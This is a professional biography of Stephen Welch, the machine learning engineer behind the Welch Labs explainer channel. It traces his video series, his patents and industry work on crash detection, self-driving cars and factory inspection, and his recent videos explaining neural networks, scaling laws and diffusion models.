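# Stephen Welch, creator of the Welch Labs explainer channel: a professional biography

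## Education and the first video series

Stephen Welch is an American machine learning engineer who makes Welch Labs, a YouTube channel about mathematics, science and artificial intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program derives its rules from examples. A typical Welch Labs video runs about 20 minutes and combines overhead shots of Welch drawing on paper with computer animation and a good deal of history. In a June 2025 interview for *-e^iπ to Watch*, The Aperiodical's series about people who make mathematics videos, Welch said he ran the channel on the side for years before going full time in 2024.

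### Two engineering degrees and a guitar start-up

Welch holds engineering degrees from Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, according to his guest biography for *Building Machine Autonomy With Neural Networks* (2019), a SuperDataScience podcast interview. The biography does not give the branches of engineering or the dates. In the interview, which includes his fullest account of the channel's early years, Welch says he did machine learning research in graduate school and has no computer science background.

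Welch loved mathematics and science as a child but fell out of love with both at college, mostly, he thinks, because of the teaching. He told The Aperiodical that he found a "dry technical husk" of the real thing there, a phrase he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and he describes Welch Labs as his attempt to improve on it. He gave this explanation in hindsight, but he was making much the same complaint in print by 2016.

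In 2012 Welch and a friend launched a start-up to build a better tool for guitar players. The product depended on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. That same year AlexNet, a network for recognizing objects in photographs, beat its rivals by so much on a standard test that it set off the modern boom in the field. Textbooks and software had not caught up. Some of the existing tools were in C++, a programming language Welch found very hard to learn, so he spent a summer on the mathematics and wrote a small library of his own in Python. He started the channel to save other people some of that work.

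Welch modeled the style on MinutePhysics, Henry Reich's YouTube channel on physics. He told the SuperDataScience podcast that he planned to "copy [Reich's] production as best I can", but with neural networks in place of physics. The first video took a few months to make. He said in 2019 and again in 2025 that it had a thousand views by the next morning, but in his second SuperDataScience interview, *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021), he said that reaching a thousand took "less than a week".

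Welch has also given different dates for the start of the channel. In a 2021 interview he said 2013, and in 2025 he said 2014. The first upload was probably in 2014. He also said in the 2021 interview that he had been making videos on and off for six or seven years, which would mean since 2014 or 2015, and a video that took months to make could easily have begun as an idea in 2013.

### Neural Networks Demystified

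That first video grew into *Neural Networks Demystified*, a series of seven short parts listed in the online course directory Class Central. Welch also published the script, formulas and code in a repository so viewers could run each step themselves.

The tiny network in the series predicts a test score from two numbers, hours of sleep and hours of study. It learns from three examples: 3 hours of sleep and 5 of study gave a score of 75, 5 and 1 gave 82, and 10 and 2 gave 93. Welch first rescales the hours and scores to lie between 0 and 1, because hours and test points are different units. The two inputs feed three units in a middle layer, which feed a single output unit. Every connection has a weight. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed S-shaped curve that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. With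 2 × 3 connections into the middle layer and 3 × 1 out of it, there are nine weights, and everything the network learns is stored in them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are terrible.

To improve them, Welch needs a measure of how bad they are. He takes the gap between each true score y and the predicted score ŷ, squares it, halves it and adds up the results:

J = Σ ½(y − ŷ)²

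Training the network means finding weights that make J small. In Part 3 of *Neural Networks Demystified*, Welch starts with what he says was his first idea, trying all the weights. Testing 1,000 values of one weight takes his computer a fraction of a second. Testing two weights at the same precision requires a million combinations and takes 62 seconds. He calculates that testing all nine would take more than a quadrillion years. The example is good teaching because it shows viewers why they need calculus.

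The calculus gives the downhill direction. If raising a weight a little increases J, the weight should come down, and vice versa. Gradient descent finds that slope for every weight, moves all of them a small step downhill, and repeats until J stops falling. Welch says this takes fewer than 100 evaluations on this problem, whereas trying everything would take 10²⁷.

Part 4 covers backpropagation, which calculates the slopes by starting at the output and working backwards. If the network predicts 0.70 and the true score is 0.75, the error is −0.05. The S-curve's steepness at that point is 0.70 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.21, and multiplying this by the error gives −0.0105, the output unit's error signal. If a middle unit sent the value 0.6 down its connection, the slope for that connection's weight is −0.0105 × 0.6, or about −0.006. The slope is negative, so this weight should go up. The middle unit's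 error signal is the output's error signal multiplied by the weight connecting the two units and by the steepness of the middle unit's own curve. The slopes of the first-layer weights follow from it in the same way. Each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, which keeps the amount of computation manageable even for networks with billions of weights.

The seven short videos leave some gaps. Douglas (2019), a learner who built a first network by following the series, calls it excellent and recalls getting an initial intuition for neural networks from it some years before, but complains that Welch "breezes through backpropagation". Part 3 also contains a mathematical slip, where Welch says that squaring the errors keeps the cost convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one bottom. That is true when the cost is plotted against the prediction, but not when it is plotted against the weights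 of a network with a middle layer. Swapping two middle units, along with their weights, doesn't change the predictions, so the best setting always has an equally good twin elsewhere. If the cost were convex, the point halfway between the twins would be just as good, but at that point the two units are identical and the network has in effect lost one. The slip does little harm in practice, and Welch points viewers to a talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun on why non-convex costs are not necessarily a problem.

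According to Welch, Part 1 of the series had about 600,000 views by May 2019 and about 700,000 by March 2021. Samay Shamdasani used the series' test-score example, with credit, in a tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp.

### Imaginary Numbers Are Real

Welch compares what came next to a band's experience after an early hit. He told SuperDataScience that he "floundered around a little bit" and made something on physics that was "okay". Then he set aside a summer for a series on the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its component frequencies. Music and audio had been among his first loves as an engineer. But the formula contains i, the square root of −1, and Welch realized that he didn't understand why it was there, although he had been using imaginary numbers for more than ten years, so the summer project became a series about i.

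He announced the series on 28 August 2015 in a blog post, Welch Labs' *Imaginary Numbers Are Real* (2015), promising all ten parts by 23 October and a workbook the same day. In February 2016, Welch Labs (2016) told followers that the channel had been inactive for three months and the series was still unfinished. The final version, listed as Class Central's *Imaginary Numbers Are Real*, has thirteen parts. Welch dropped a planned episode on applications and added one on multiplying complex numbers and three that end with Riemann surfaces, a much more advanced topic than the high school material he began with.

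In the opening episode, Welch draws the curve y = x² + 1, which never touches the horizontal axis and so seems to have no solution at y = 0. He then pulls the curve up out of the paper into a surface that does reach zero. For that shot, he built a four-axis camera rig, wrote the code to control it, and taught himself 3D animation and compositing.

The next three episodes give the history, and the argument in them is better than the usual classroom introduction. A textbook tends to bring in i to solve x² + 1 = 0, and a sceptical student can fairly reply that the equation simply has no solution. Welch uses a cubic equation instead, because a cubic curve runs from far below the axis to far above it (or the reverse) and has to cross somewhere. His example comes from Girolamo Cardano, the sixteenth-century Italian who published the formula for such equations:

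x³ = 15x + 4

For an equation of the form x³ = cx + d, Cardano's formula is

x = ∛(d/2 + √(d²/4 − c³/27)) + ∛(d/2 − √(d²/4 − c³/27))

With c = 15 and d = 4, the part under the square root is 4 − 125 = −121. Cardano was stuck because he had no number whose square was −121. Yet the equation has an ordinary solution, 4, since 64 = 60 + 4.

Rafael Bombelli, a generation later, got through by letting the root of −1 stand as a number in its own right. Then √−121 is 11i, and the formula reads

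x = ∛(2 + 11i) + ∛(2 − 11i)

Bombelli guessed that the two cube roots have the forms a + bi and a − bi, so that the imaginary parts cancel and the sum is 2a. As the answer is 4, a must be 2. Cubing 2 + bi and matching the result to 2 + 11i then gives b = 1. The check takes two lines:

(2 + i)² = 4 + 4i − 1 = 3 + 4i

(2 + i)³ = (3 + 4i)(2 + i) = 6 + 3i + 8i − 4 = 2 + 11i

So x = (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4. The calculation uses i even though the problem and its answer involve only real numbers.

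One obvious objection to Bombelli's method is that he needed the answer in order to find it. Welch concedes that the method looks like a hack and promises a better one, which depends on the picture he draws in Part 5. Multiplying by −1 turns an arrow on the number line through 180 degrees, so a number that gives −1 when multiplied by itself should turn it through 90 degrees, which puts i at right angles to the line. Numbers are then points on a plane, and multiplying two of them multiplies their lengths and adds their angles. A cube root can therefore be found without guessing, by taking the cube root of the length and a third of the angle. For example, 2 + 11i has length √125 and an angle of about 79.7 degrees, so its cube root has length √5 and an angle of about 26.6 degrees, which is 2 + i.

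*Imaginary Numbers Are Real Workbook* (Welch, 2016) opens with a quotation from the mathematician Edward Frenkel, who compares school mathematics to an art class where pupils learn to paint a fence and never see the great masters. Welch applies the comparison to homework, using "fence-painting exercises" to mean the same problem repeated with slightly different numbers. "I hate this stuff," he writes. His own exercises come in four kinds, which he labels discussion, drill, critical thinking and challenge.

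The drills are closer to fence painting than Welch admits. One set has the reader plot and solve five quadratic equations in a row, though he chose them with some care. The first two factor neatly, the third has only one root, the fourth needs the quadratic formula, and the fifth is x² + 1 = 0, whose plot never meets the x-axis. In the next exercise, the reader has to say what the formula is good for. Elsewhere the reader cuts 13 feet from a 10-foot rope and has to decide whether the answer, −3, means anything. A run of eight exercises then breaks Bombelli's solution into steps for the reader to prove, and a challenge problem after it leads to the equation's other two solutions, −2 + √3 and −2 − √3, which the videos leave out. In a footnote, Welch withdraws his statement in the Part 2 video that Niccolò Tartaglia, a rival of Cardano's, falsely claimed to be able to solve certain cubics.

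The series became the channel's most popular work. Its first episode had about three million views by May 2019, and Welch says he has spoken to many teachers who use the series in high school classes. He later made a printed book to go with it. *How Imaginary Numbers Were Invented* (Muller, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2021), a video for the much larger channel Veritasium, recommends the series and credits a Stephen Welch among its writers. Given the subject, this is almost certainly the same person.

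### Decision trees and vibrating strings

For his next machine learning series, Welch chose decision trees, an older method than neural networks. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input, with an answer at the end of every branch. The February 2016 Welch Labs post said that trees were easy for beginners to understand, that industry used them everywhere, and that they had repeatedly beaten other models in Welch's own work because he could explain the result to anyone. "Try that with a Neural Network!" he added. He planned to premiere the series that April at ML Conf, a machine learning conference in New York.

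The resulting fifteen-part series, which Class Central lists as *Learning To See*, is about a single task, getting a decision tree to count the fingers in an image. The early titles are about writing rules by hand, and the later ones are about having a computer find them. Welch had already met the difficulty with this approach when working with the nine weights, since there are far too many possible trees to try. The standard workaround is a greedy algorithm, which picks the question that best separates the examples, does the same within each branch, and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Questions are commonly scored by how much uncertainty their answers remove. If half the images show one finger and half show two, a question that separates them perfectly removes all of the uncertainty, while one that leaves an even mix on both sides removes none. Welch called one of the last parts "Let's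 Get Greedy" and the final one "Information".

He had planned to continue through the other schools of machine learning, roughly in the order of Pedro Domingos's popular book *The Master Algorithm*. Instead he returned to a musical subject, vibrating strings. Part 3 of Welch Labs' *How to Science*, dated 10 December 2017, covers Marin Mersenne, who wanted to know how fast a string vibrates at a time when no instrument could measure it. Mersenne used longer and longer strings, some of them over 100 feet, until the vibrations were slow enough for one person to count while another counted the swings of a pendulum. Part 4, from two weeks later, uses such counts to show that doubling a string's length halves its frequency, which gives the law that frequency equals a constant divided by length.

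Part 5 of *How to Science* (2018), dated 29 January, shows that a string's frequency follows the square root of its tension. The video begins with the guess that doubling the tension might double the frequency, since tighter strings vibrate faster. Increasing the weight pulling on the string from 1,000 to 2,000 grams raises the frequency by a factor of only 1.4. Doubling the frequency takes four times the tension, and tripling it takes nine times. By then Welch had found his next subject at work, where he was building software for self-driving cars.

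## Machine learning jobs, teaching and the self-driving series

Welch studied electrical engineering at Georgia Tech from 2005 to 2009. He took only two computer science courses because, he told SuperDataScience in 2021, he "thought coding was lame" at 18. He went to Berkeley in the fall of 2010 to study environmental engineering, hoping to do something about climate change, according to his February 2021 blog post *Coming up for Air*. Much of the climate research there was about policy, but he saw himself as an engineer. He joined a project that used machine learning and a network of sensors to study snowmelt in the Sierra Nevada, a major source of California's water. Most of his later jobs also involved using machine learning to interpret streams of sensor data.

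### Crash detection and the patents

Welch's 2021 SuperDataScience biography credits him with a crash detection algorithm that runs in over a million vehicles as part of Verizon Hum, a plug-in device and service for cars. *Automatic Vehicle Crash Detection Using Onboard Devices* (Barfield and Welch, 2016), a Verizon patent application from September 2014, probably describes the method. Welch's co-inventor is James Ronald Barfield Jr.

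A small device in the car measures acceleration. When a reading passes a threshold, the device calculates a few figures from the readings around that moment, such as the total acceleration in a short window before the jolt and the largest value near it. A pothole can shake a car as sharply as a light collision, so the size of the jolt alone is presumably not enough to identify a crash. A decision tree uses the figures to classify the event as a crash or not. If it is classified as a crash, the device alerts a call center, where an operator talks to the driver and decides whether to send help.

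To train the tree, Barfield and Welch needed past jolts labeled as crashes or non-crashes, and they got many of these labels from the call center. A jolt counted as a crash if the driver told the operator so or if emergency services went out, and software could sort the jolts by searching the call logs for keywords. They wanted to catch every serious crash, but false alarms annoy drivers and cost money. When Welch wrote in February 2016 that trees had repeatedly beaten other models in his own work, he may well have had this project in mind.

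The same biography credits Welch with more than ten US patents. Trea's directory page *Stephen Christopher Welch* lists eleven, granted between 2015 and 2019 to an inventor in Atlanta. Nine belong to Verizon companies and one to HTI IP, several of whose other applications ended up with Verizon. Barfield is a co-inventor on all ten. Three of these are for personal emergency alarms, including two for detecting falls. The rest cover detecting crashes, predicting collisions, telling whether a phone's owner is driving, checking car batteries, predicting which part will fail, aligning a car's accelerometer and delivering parcels by drone to a moving vehicle. Patent Leaderboard's *Stephen Christopher Welch* also lists eleven patents, but it leaves out a guitar patent that Trea lists and includes one for managing hospitality at the Olympics. The Olympics patent has different co-inventors and is probably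 another Stephen Welch's.

The guitar patent came out of the start-up, which was called Intuitive Pickups, and it makes the match with the YouTuber close to certain. A pickup attached to an acoustic guitar tends to sound thin. A microphone sounds better but can howl with feedback on stage. Welch (2014), in *Musical Instrument Pickup Signal Processor*, proposes recording one guitar through both at once. If A is a table of the pickup readings and b is the microphone signal, the task is to find the coefficients x that bring Ax as close as possible to b. Least squares gives the answer directly:

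x̂ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb

On stage, a small processor applies the coefficients to the pickup signal, and the result approximates what the microphone would have recorded. Welch also suggests training a neural network for this task, using the same error measure as in *Neural Networks Demystified*.

Neither biography gives dates for the Verizon work. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, and the Verizon applications were published between 2014 and 2017, so most of the work was probably done from 2013 to 2015, when the channel was new.

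### Autonomous Fusion, consulting and Mariner

Welch then became vice president of machine learning at Autonomous Fusion, a self-driving start-up in Atlanta. The company had experience with electric vehicles and was called Wheego Technologies until March 2018. When the name changed, its chief executive, Mike McQuary, said that all its hiring and research over the previous two years had been in AI software (Autonomous Fusion, 2018). One of its methods was behavioral cloning, or training a network to copy human drivers. Welch led the team that built vision software for driver assistance and self-driving. He later said he spent his time training models and trying to make them as safe as he could.

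Welch told SuperDataScience in May 2019 that he had started taking consulting projects in late 2018 or early 2019. By then he was living in Charlotte, North Carolina, and he ran the practice under the name Welch Labs, with a couple of students working for him part time. His 2019 biography says he worked at Autonomous Fusion "before founding Welch Labs", which must refer to the consulting practice, because the channel was already several years old when he left the company.

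By March 2021 Welch was vice president of data science at Mariner, which uses deep learning to inspect factory products. That month, his SuperDataScience host said Welch had been moving into the Mariner job at the time of his first interview. In 2019, however, Welch had described the factory work as a Welch Labs project, so the consulting most likely turned into the job. He left Mariner between the March 2021 interview and 2024, when he began working on the channel full time.

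### Finding defects in factories

In some factories, people spend 10- or 12-hour shifts looking for flaws in products. Welch wanted to help these inspectors do their job better, without necessarily replacing them. New customers of Mariner's product, Spyglass Visual Inspection, start with a 30-day trial, according to the company's sales document. Cameras photograph the factory's products, and its quality staff find the defects in the images and sort them by type. Mariner's data scientists then train a model on the labeled images and show the customer the results.

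The trial was easier than deployment. Welch told SuperDataScience in 2021 that he could promise a customer something like 98% accuracy by the first interview, but that getting the models into production and keeping them working had been "a journey". On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 98% accuracy means 200 wrong decisions a day, and Welch said production needed 99-point-something percent.

The rest of the difficulty was software engineering. A production line can't wait for a distant server or stop when the internet goes down, so the model runs on a computer inside the factory. Some customers have one computer per factory and others have one per production line. If an operator sees that the model missed a defect, she corrects the error in an app. The image and its new label go to a database, Mariner retrains the model in the cloud, and the new version goes back to the factory. A fault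 at any step can cause trouble, and the factory computers sometimes overheat.

Late on a Friday in August 2020, just after one customer's first production line went live, the team found that the operators' part of the program used more and more memory until it crashed, every 8 to 12 hours. The customer needed the system day and night, so the engineers took turns restarting it by hand every six hours over the weekend and released a fix the following week. Welch writes that he worked 60- to 80-hour weeks for four months to reach this launch.

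In the 2019 SuperDataScience interview, Welch said that algorithms had become so good that labels were now the bottleneck. His team spent most of its time on labels, and he had heard Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, describe much the same problem in self-driving. Labeling is difficult partly because people disagree. Welch said in 2021 that three quality engineers might give different answers about the same part. If two inspectors disagree about 5% of parts, a pass-or-fail model can agree with only one of them on each of those parts, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 97.5%. The factory has to settle what counts as a defect before a better network can help.

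Getting enough labels is also hard because each factory has its own products and flaws, whereas every self-driving company needs software that recognizes cars. Welch thought collecting 10,000 labeled examples would be very hard for a manufacturer, 1,000 still fairly hard, and 100 feasible. He knew of only one good open dataset in the field. He hoped for methods that could learn mostly from unlabeled images and was advising a student who worked on them, but as of early 2021 he had seen none he would put into a factory.

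### Teaching at UNC Charlotte

Welch taught a graduate course in computer vision each fall at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and found some of his consulting work and his first employees through it. He had taught it three times by the end of 2020, so he probably started in 2018. His title is associate professor in the 2019 biography and adjunct professor in the 2021 one. The second is probably right, since adjunct is the usual title for a part-time teacher. The class had about 60 students according to Welch, and more than 60 according to the 2021 biography.

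The course is mainly about training deep learning models. Students often asked for more on deploying them, which got one lecture at most. Welch told SuperDataScience that deployment could easily fill its own course, though the material might be out of date in two years.

Welch said in 2019 that many job applicants put a popular machine learning tool on their résumés after running a few tutorials, so in interviews he tried to find out whether they had ever got stuck on something and built something new. He advised beginners to choose one area and put five to ten times as much effort into it as into following news of the field. He thought a summer of focused work was enough to start solving real problems.

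### The self-driving series

Welch's students train neural networks, including a copy of one that steered a vehicle in the 1980s. That network is also an important part of his series on self-driving cars, which was the channel's newest series in May 2019. Welch considered self-driving one of the most interesting applied AI problems of the time, and he had met with people in the industry through his job.

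The story he told SuperDataScience begins in the 1960s with Frank Rosenblatt, who promoted the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, and made extravagant claims about it to the press. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then published a book about problems a perceptron can't solve, and neural networks went out of fashion. A standard example is answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two yes corners are diagonally opposite. A perceptron can only divide the square with a straight line, and no straight line separates the yes corners from the no corners. A network with a middle layer can solve the problem, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train one with backpropagation.

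Hinton was then at Carnegie Mellon University, where the graduate student Dean Pomerleau worked on robot vehicles. By Welch's account, Pomerleau had enough contact with Hinton's group to wonder whether a neural network could drive. Welch dates the resulting system, ALVINN, to about 1986, probably two or three years too early. He is right that it was one of the first successful uses of a network with more than one layer. Pomerleau explains the thinking behind it in a phone call that Welch included in the series.

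ALVINN is an example of end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers record a person driving and train the network to choose the same steering angle for each image, without telling it what a lane marking is. Welch was amazed that this works at all. He said that Nvidia, the chipmaker, had done the same in 2016 with a much deeper network, which drove very well on many kinds of road.

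But he said such a system is hard to test and make reliable. Other self-driving software has separate parts for recognizing what is around the car, working out where the car is, and deciding what to do. If a car using such software fails to brake for a cyclist, engineers can check whether the first part recognized the cyclist. An end-to-end network gives them only a steering angle, so when the angle is wrong they can't easily find out why. Retraining the network to fix one mistake may also cause another.

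Separate parts make testing easier, but driving decisions are still hard. Welch agreed with many in the industry that deciding what to do was the hardest part, because other drivers react to what the car does. A recording of a car waiting at a junction can't show how other drivers would have reacted if it had pulled out. A program can learn this by trial and error, most safely in a simulator.

### Views and forecasts in 2019

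Welch likes a remark by George Hotz, a hacker who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai: "All simulators are doomed to succeed." Welch takes it to mean that a model can do well in a simulator by learning its quirks, yet not be much good on a road. He noted that some people think building a simulator as realistic as the world would be harder than learning from the world itself. He still thought it would be foolish not to use simulators, especially for practicing decisions around other drivers.

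He also explained the scale engineers use to rate self-driving. A level one car does one thing for the driver, such as keeping its distance from the car ahead. Level two adds steering, as in Tesla's Autopilot, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level three, the car drives itself in certain conditions and asks the driver to take over when they end. Level four needs no driver within a limited area. Welch's example was Waymo, Google's self-driving offshoot, which was running cars in part of Phoenix. A level five car can drive itself anywhere.

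Tesla planned to move up the automation scale gradually. Welch said Google had considered doing the same and tested the idea by letting its own engineers use self-driving cars if they agreed to pay attention. A camera in the car showed them texting and eating. Partly for that reason, Google decided that people were a poor backup and aimed for full autonomy. Welch had changed his mind two or three times about which company was right. He had also wavered on whether cars needed lidar, a laser scanner that cost tens of thousands of dollars at the time, or could rely on cameras and radar.

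He didn't believe any self-driving car could be perfectly safe. A pedestrian on a city sidewalk may be a foot away from traffic moving at 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 meters per second. Even if a car at that speed reacts instantly and brakes hard, at about 7 meters per second squared, it needs about 17 meters to stop (15.6² ÷ (2 × 7)). If someone steps out closer than that, the car can't stop in time.

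Some deaths would therefore remain, and Welch wasn't sure that people would accept them. If cars were ten times safer than human drivers, he reasoned, US road deaths would fall from about 35,000 a year to 3,500, but machines might cause those 3,500. He thought many people would not be comfortable with a machine killing someone in their family, even for the greater good. He added that this level of safety would be hard to prove. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so there is about one death per 90 million miles. Cars ten times safer would have one per 900 million miles, and a company would have to drive several times that distance to be confident of the figure.

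Welch also predicted that robotaxis would start to appear in cities over the next five to ten years, and that level five everywhere was 10 to 20 years away, between 2029 and 2039. He warned that people much smarter than him expected faster progress. The robotaxi forecast was looking reasonable six years later in Atlanta, where he used to work. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Another autonomous vehicle company is coming to Atlanta* (2025), Amazon's self-driving company Zoox was about to bring a small test fleet to the city, its seventh test market, and Uber and Lyft both planned to offer self-driving cars there that summer. These plans are little evidence for or against his level five forecast, because a car that works only in chosen cities is at level four at best.

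### Coming up for air

Welch wrote *Coming up for Air* after a week off at the end of 2020, his first proper rest since the factory launch. It lists ten subjects he wished he had thought about more that year, most of them about AI, work or education. The first is how to let people without technical training use deep learning. Welch guessed that a quarter of manufacturing at best was using it, and most companies can't pay a data scientist to spend six months on one unusual defect. He had found that his models often helped more when data scientists got out of the way of the people who knew the product, but he didn't think anyone had worked out how those people should deal with a model.

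The launch had also changed how he worked with colleagues. He used to solve a problem alone and then present the answer, but now he preferred to show them a half-formed idea, because they would understand his choices and be more likely to support them. He still saw a place for working alone, writing that teams don't write novels, just as individuals don't write operating systems.

Welch had to teach his fall 2020 course entirely online, and he writes that "it sucked", though he praises the students and teaching assistants. In a classroom he could see who was falling behind, and teaching there gave him energy. Online lectures left him exhausted. Yet as an undergraduate he had found MIT's free linear algebra videos much better than the lectures he was attending, so he wondered what universities would be for in this century. He had no answer, but he knew that he learned best by trying something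 hard, failing, buying every book that might help, reading the useful parts and trying again. Failing first makes the problem real to him, whereas most of school had felt fake.

Welch also noticed that in three years his course had not had one Black or brown student from Charlotte, which had ranked last among 50 American cities for upward mobility. He acknowledges that local students may have gone to college elsewhere, but he doubts that it was a coincidence. He admits that he had done almost nothing about such problems beyond some small donations.

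Meanwhile, the channel had gone quiet, partly because of work and partly because Welch was afraid of being wrong in public. He researched and wrote his videos largely alone, so other people could catch his mistakes only after he had published. AI was a particularly difficult subject because it moved so fast, whereas nothing in his series on imaginary numbers was newer than about 1860. He told SuperDataScience that he had half written a series on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, but every time he had a decent script, a new paper came out.

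## Full-time work on AI explainers since 2024

Welch was posting again by July 2023, with videos about the Manhattan Project. He marked his return with a short video called "It's been a while..." and made several clips recommending books about Robert Oppenheimer, the subject of a big film that summer. He then made videos on logarithms, the April 2024 eclipse and Johannes Kepler's efforts to work out the orbit of Mars. Welch had told SuperDataScience in 2021 that the channel had never been a full-time job, but it became one in 2024.

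He described the new arrangement to The Aperiodical in June 2025 as "me and a couple freelancers", with a target of one video a month. He didn't name the freelancers, but they are probably Sam Baskin and Pranav Gundu, who share the production credit with him on a July 2025 video, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?* All three names also appear on a video from that December. Alongside the hand drawing, Welch makes many of the animations with manim, free software that Grant Sanderson first wrote for his own mathematics channel, 3Blue1Brown.

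The credits also show how he now deals with his old fear of being wrong in public. For the July video he published his code and thanked Jonathan Ho, who had worked on two of the main papers it covers. In the notes under the video he listed his simplifications and added a correction from another researcher.

### The turn to AI

The first full-length AI video of this period was "The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]", about the 2012 network that started the modern AI boom. It must be from 2024, because it appears in the Welch Labs upload list after the eclipse video and just before one on Euler's formula, which Welch dates to that year. A video on neural scaling laws followed, probably in the autumn if he was keeping to one a month. He then released two videos on Kepler and Schrödinger's equation, followed by "The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]", about the study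 of what a model's internal parts compute, and "ChatGPT is made from 100 million of these [The Perceptron]".

Welch's video "How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]", out by March 2025, explains a change the Chinese company DeepSeek made to the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. As a transformer writes, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier word to avoid recomputing them, and in a long text these lists take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's models store one much shorter list per word and recover the two longer lists from it. This method is called multi-head latent attention, the MLA of the title.

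Five of the eight full-length videos from the AlexNet video to the DeepSeek video are about AI, and the eight average about 23 minutes. Welch was partly returning to neural networks, the channel's first subject. He had wanted to make the perceptron video for years. In 2019 he told SuperDataScience that he had found some "pretty ridiculous" old New York Times quotations about the perceptron and hoped to use them.

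Welch released another video on how models learn, *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI*, some time after March 2025. Welch Labs' *What the Books Get Wrong about AI [Double Descent]* (2025), dated 19 October, is about a rule in standard textbooks such as *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. According to this rule, a model's errors on new data fall and then rise as the model gets bigger, because a big enough model starts fitting chance details in its training examples. Welch had already devoted an episode of his decision tree series, "Bias Variance Throwdown", to the same trade-off.

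The errors can fall a second time with very large networks. When a simple model has exactly as many adjustable numbers as training examples, usually only one setting of those numbers matches every example, and the model's predictions may swing wildly between examples. When it has far more adjustable numbers than examples, infinitely many settings match them all, and training tends to find one that gives fairly smooth predictions.

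### Neural scaling laws

The scaling video is titled *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. The line is on a graph of a language model's error against the computing power used to train it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, averaged over a lot of text. A model that typically gives the right word a 1 in 20 chance has an error of about 3.0, and one that typically gives it a 1 in 10 chance has an error of about 2.3.

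Over a wide range, the error L follows a power law in the computing power C:

L = aC^(−α)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − α log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On logarithmic axes, each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so a straight line means that every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same percentage. With α at 0.05, close to what OpenAI's researchers measured in 2020, the cut is about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power.

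A model's error falls during training and then levels off. A larger model takes more computing power to train, but its error levels off lower. Plotting the curves for models of many sizes on one graph shows the lowest error for each amount of computing power, and these points form the line in Welch's title. "Can't cross" is a little strong, though, because Welch lists two papers under the video that "appear to pass" the line.

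The line can't stay straight forever either. Kasy (2026), in *Double descent in linear models*, a set of slides by an Oxford economist, gives a fuller version that Google DeepMind published in 2022:

L(n, d) = A/nᵃ + B/dᵇ + L₀

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the size of the model. The last term, L₀, is the error that would remain even with unlimited data and an infinitely large model, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. As the other two terms shrink, the curve flattens at L₀. Making the model bigger can't bring the error down to L₀ by itself, because it doesn't change the first term.

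Welch introduces the video by asking, "Have we discovered an ideal gas law for AI?" The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Scientists found this relationship by measurement well before they could explain it by the motion of molecules. Scaling laws also came from measurement, and it isn't settled whether they reflect something basic about learning or only describe the networks people happen to build now.

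*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, a paper on Welch's reading list, proposes one explanation. Suppose the data can vary in m independent ways, so the examples lie on an m-dimensional surface. Halving the distance between neighboring examples then takes 2ᵐ times as many examples. If the model fills the gaps with straight lines, its error shrinks with the square of that distance, and its squared error with the fourth power. The squared error is therefore proportional to n^(−4/m), where n is the number of examples. This is a power law whose exponent is small when the data are complicated. An exponent of 0.05 would require m = 80. The argument accounts for the straight line on a log-log plot, but it is hard to test on language, where m is hard to measure.

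### The 3Blue1Brown video

Sanderson had recently become a father and wanted new videos to appear on 3Blue1Brown during his paternity leave. He asked a few creators whose work he enjoyed to make guest videos, and paid for them with some of his viewers' contributions through the membership site Patreon. Welch's 37-minute video came out on 25 July 2025. Welch wrote the script with feedback from Sanderson. At the end of the video, Sanderson calls Welch's imaginary numbers series "completely iconic".

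In *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, Welch starts with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of 512 numbers, which Welch treats as an arrow in 512-dimensional space. The similarity of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

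Welch's example uses three captioned pictures, of a cat, a dog and himself. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for the six incorrect pairings. OpenAI did this with 400 million captioned images. Welch then took two photos of himself, one with a hat and one without, and subtracted the vector for one from the vector for the other. Out of a few hundred common words, the closest match to the difference was "hat", followed by "cap" and "helmet", though the similarity for "hat" was only 0.165.

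CLIP can only turn pictures into vectors, so Welch needs a diffusion model to turn vectors back into pictures. Developers of these models add noise to training images step by step until only noise remains, then train a network to remove it. Welch had assumed that the network learned to remove one step of noise at a time. But in 2020, a team at Berkeley got very good images by training a network to predict all the added noise at once, which seemed to him like a harder task.

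To show why it works, he shrinks the images to two pixels. Each image is then a point on a graph, with one pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. He pretends that all realistic images lie on a spiral. Adding noise moves a point in a random direction, so adding noise repeatedly sends the point on a random walk away from the spiral.

Welch says one can prove that predicting the last step of the walk amounts to predicting the total noise divided by the number of steps. Someone who sees only where a walk of 100 equally random steps ended can't tell the last step from the others, so the best guess for it is a hundredth of the best guess for the whole walk. The network therefore learns the same thing on average from both tasks, but it learns much faster from the total, because a single step is mostly chance while the total leads straight back to the starting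 point.

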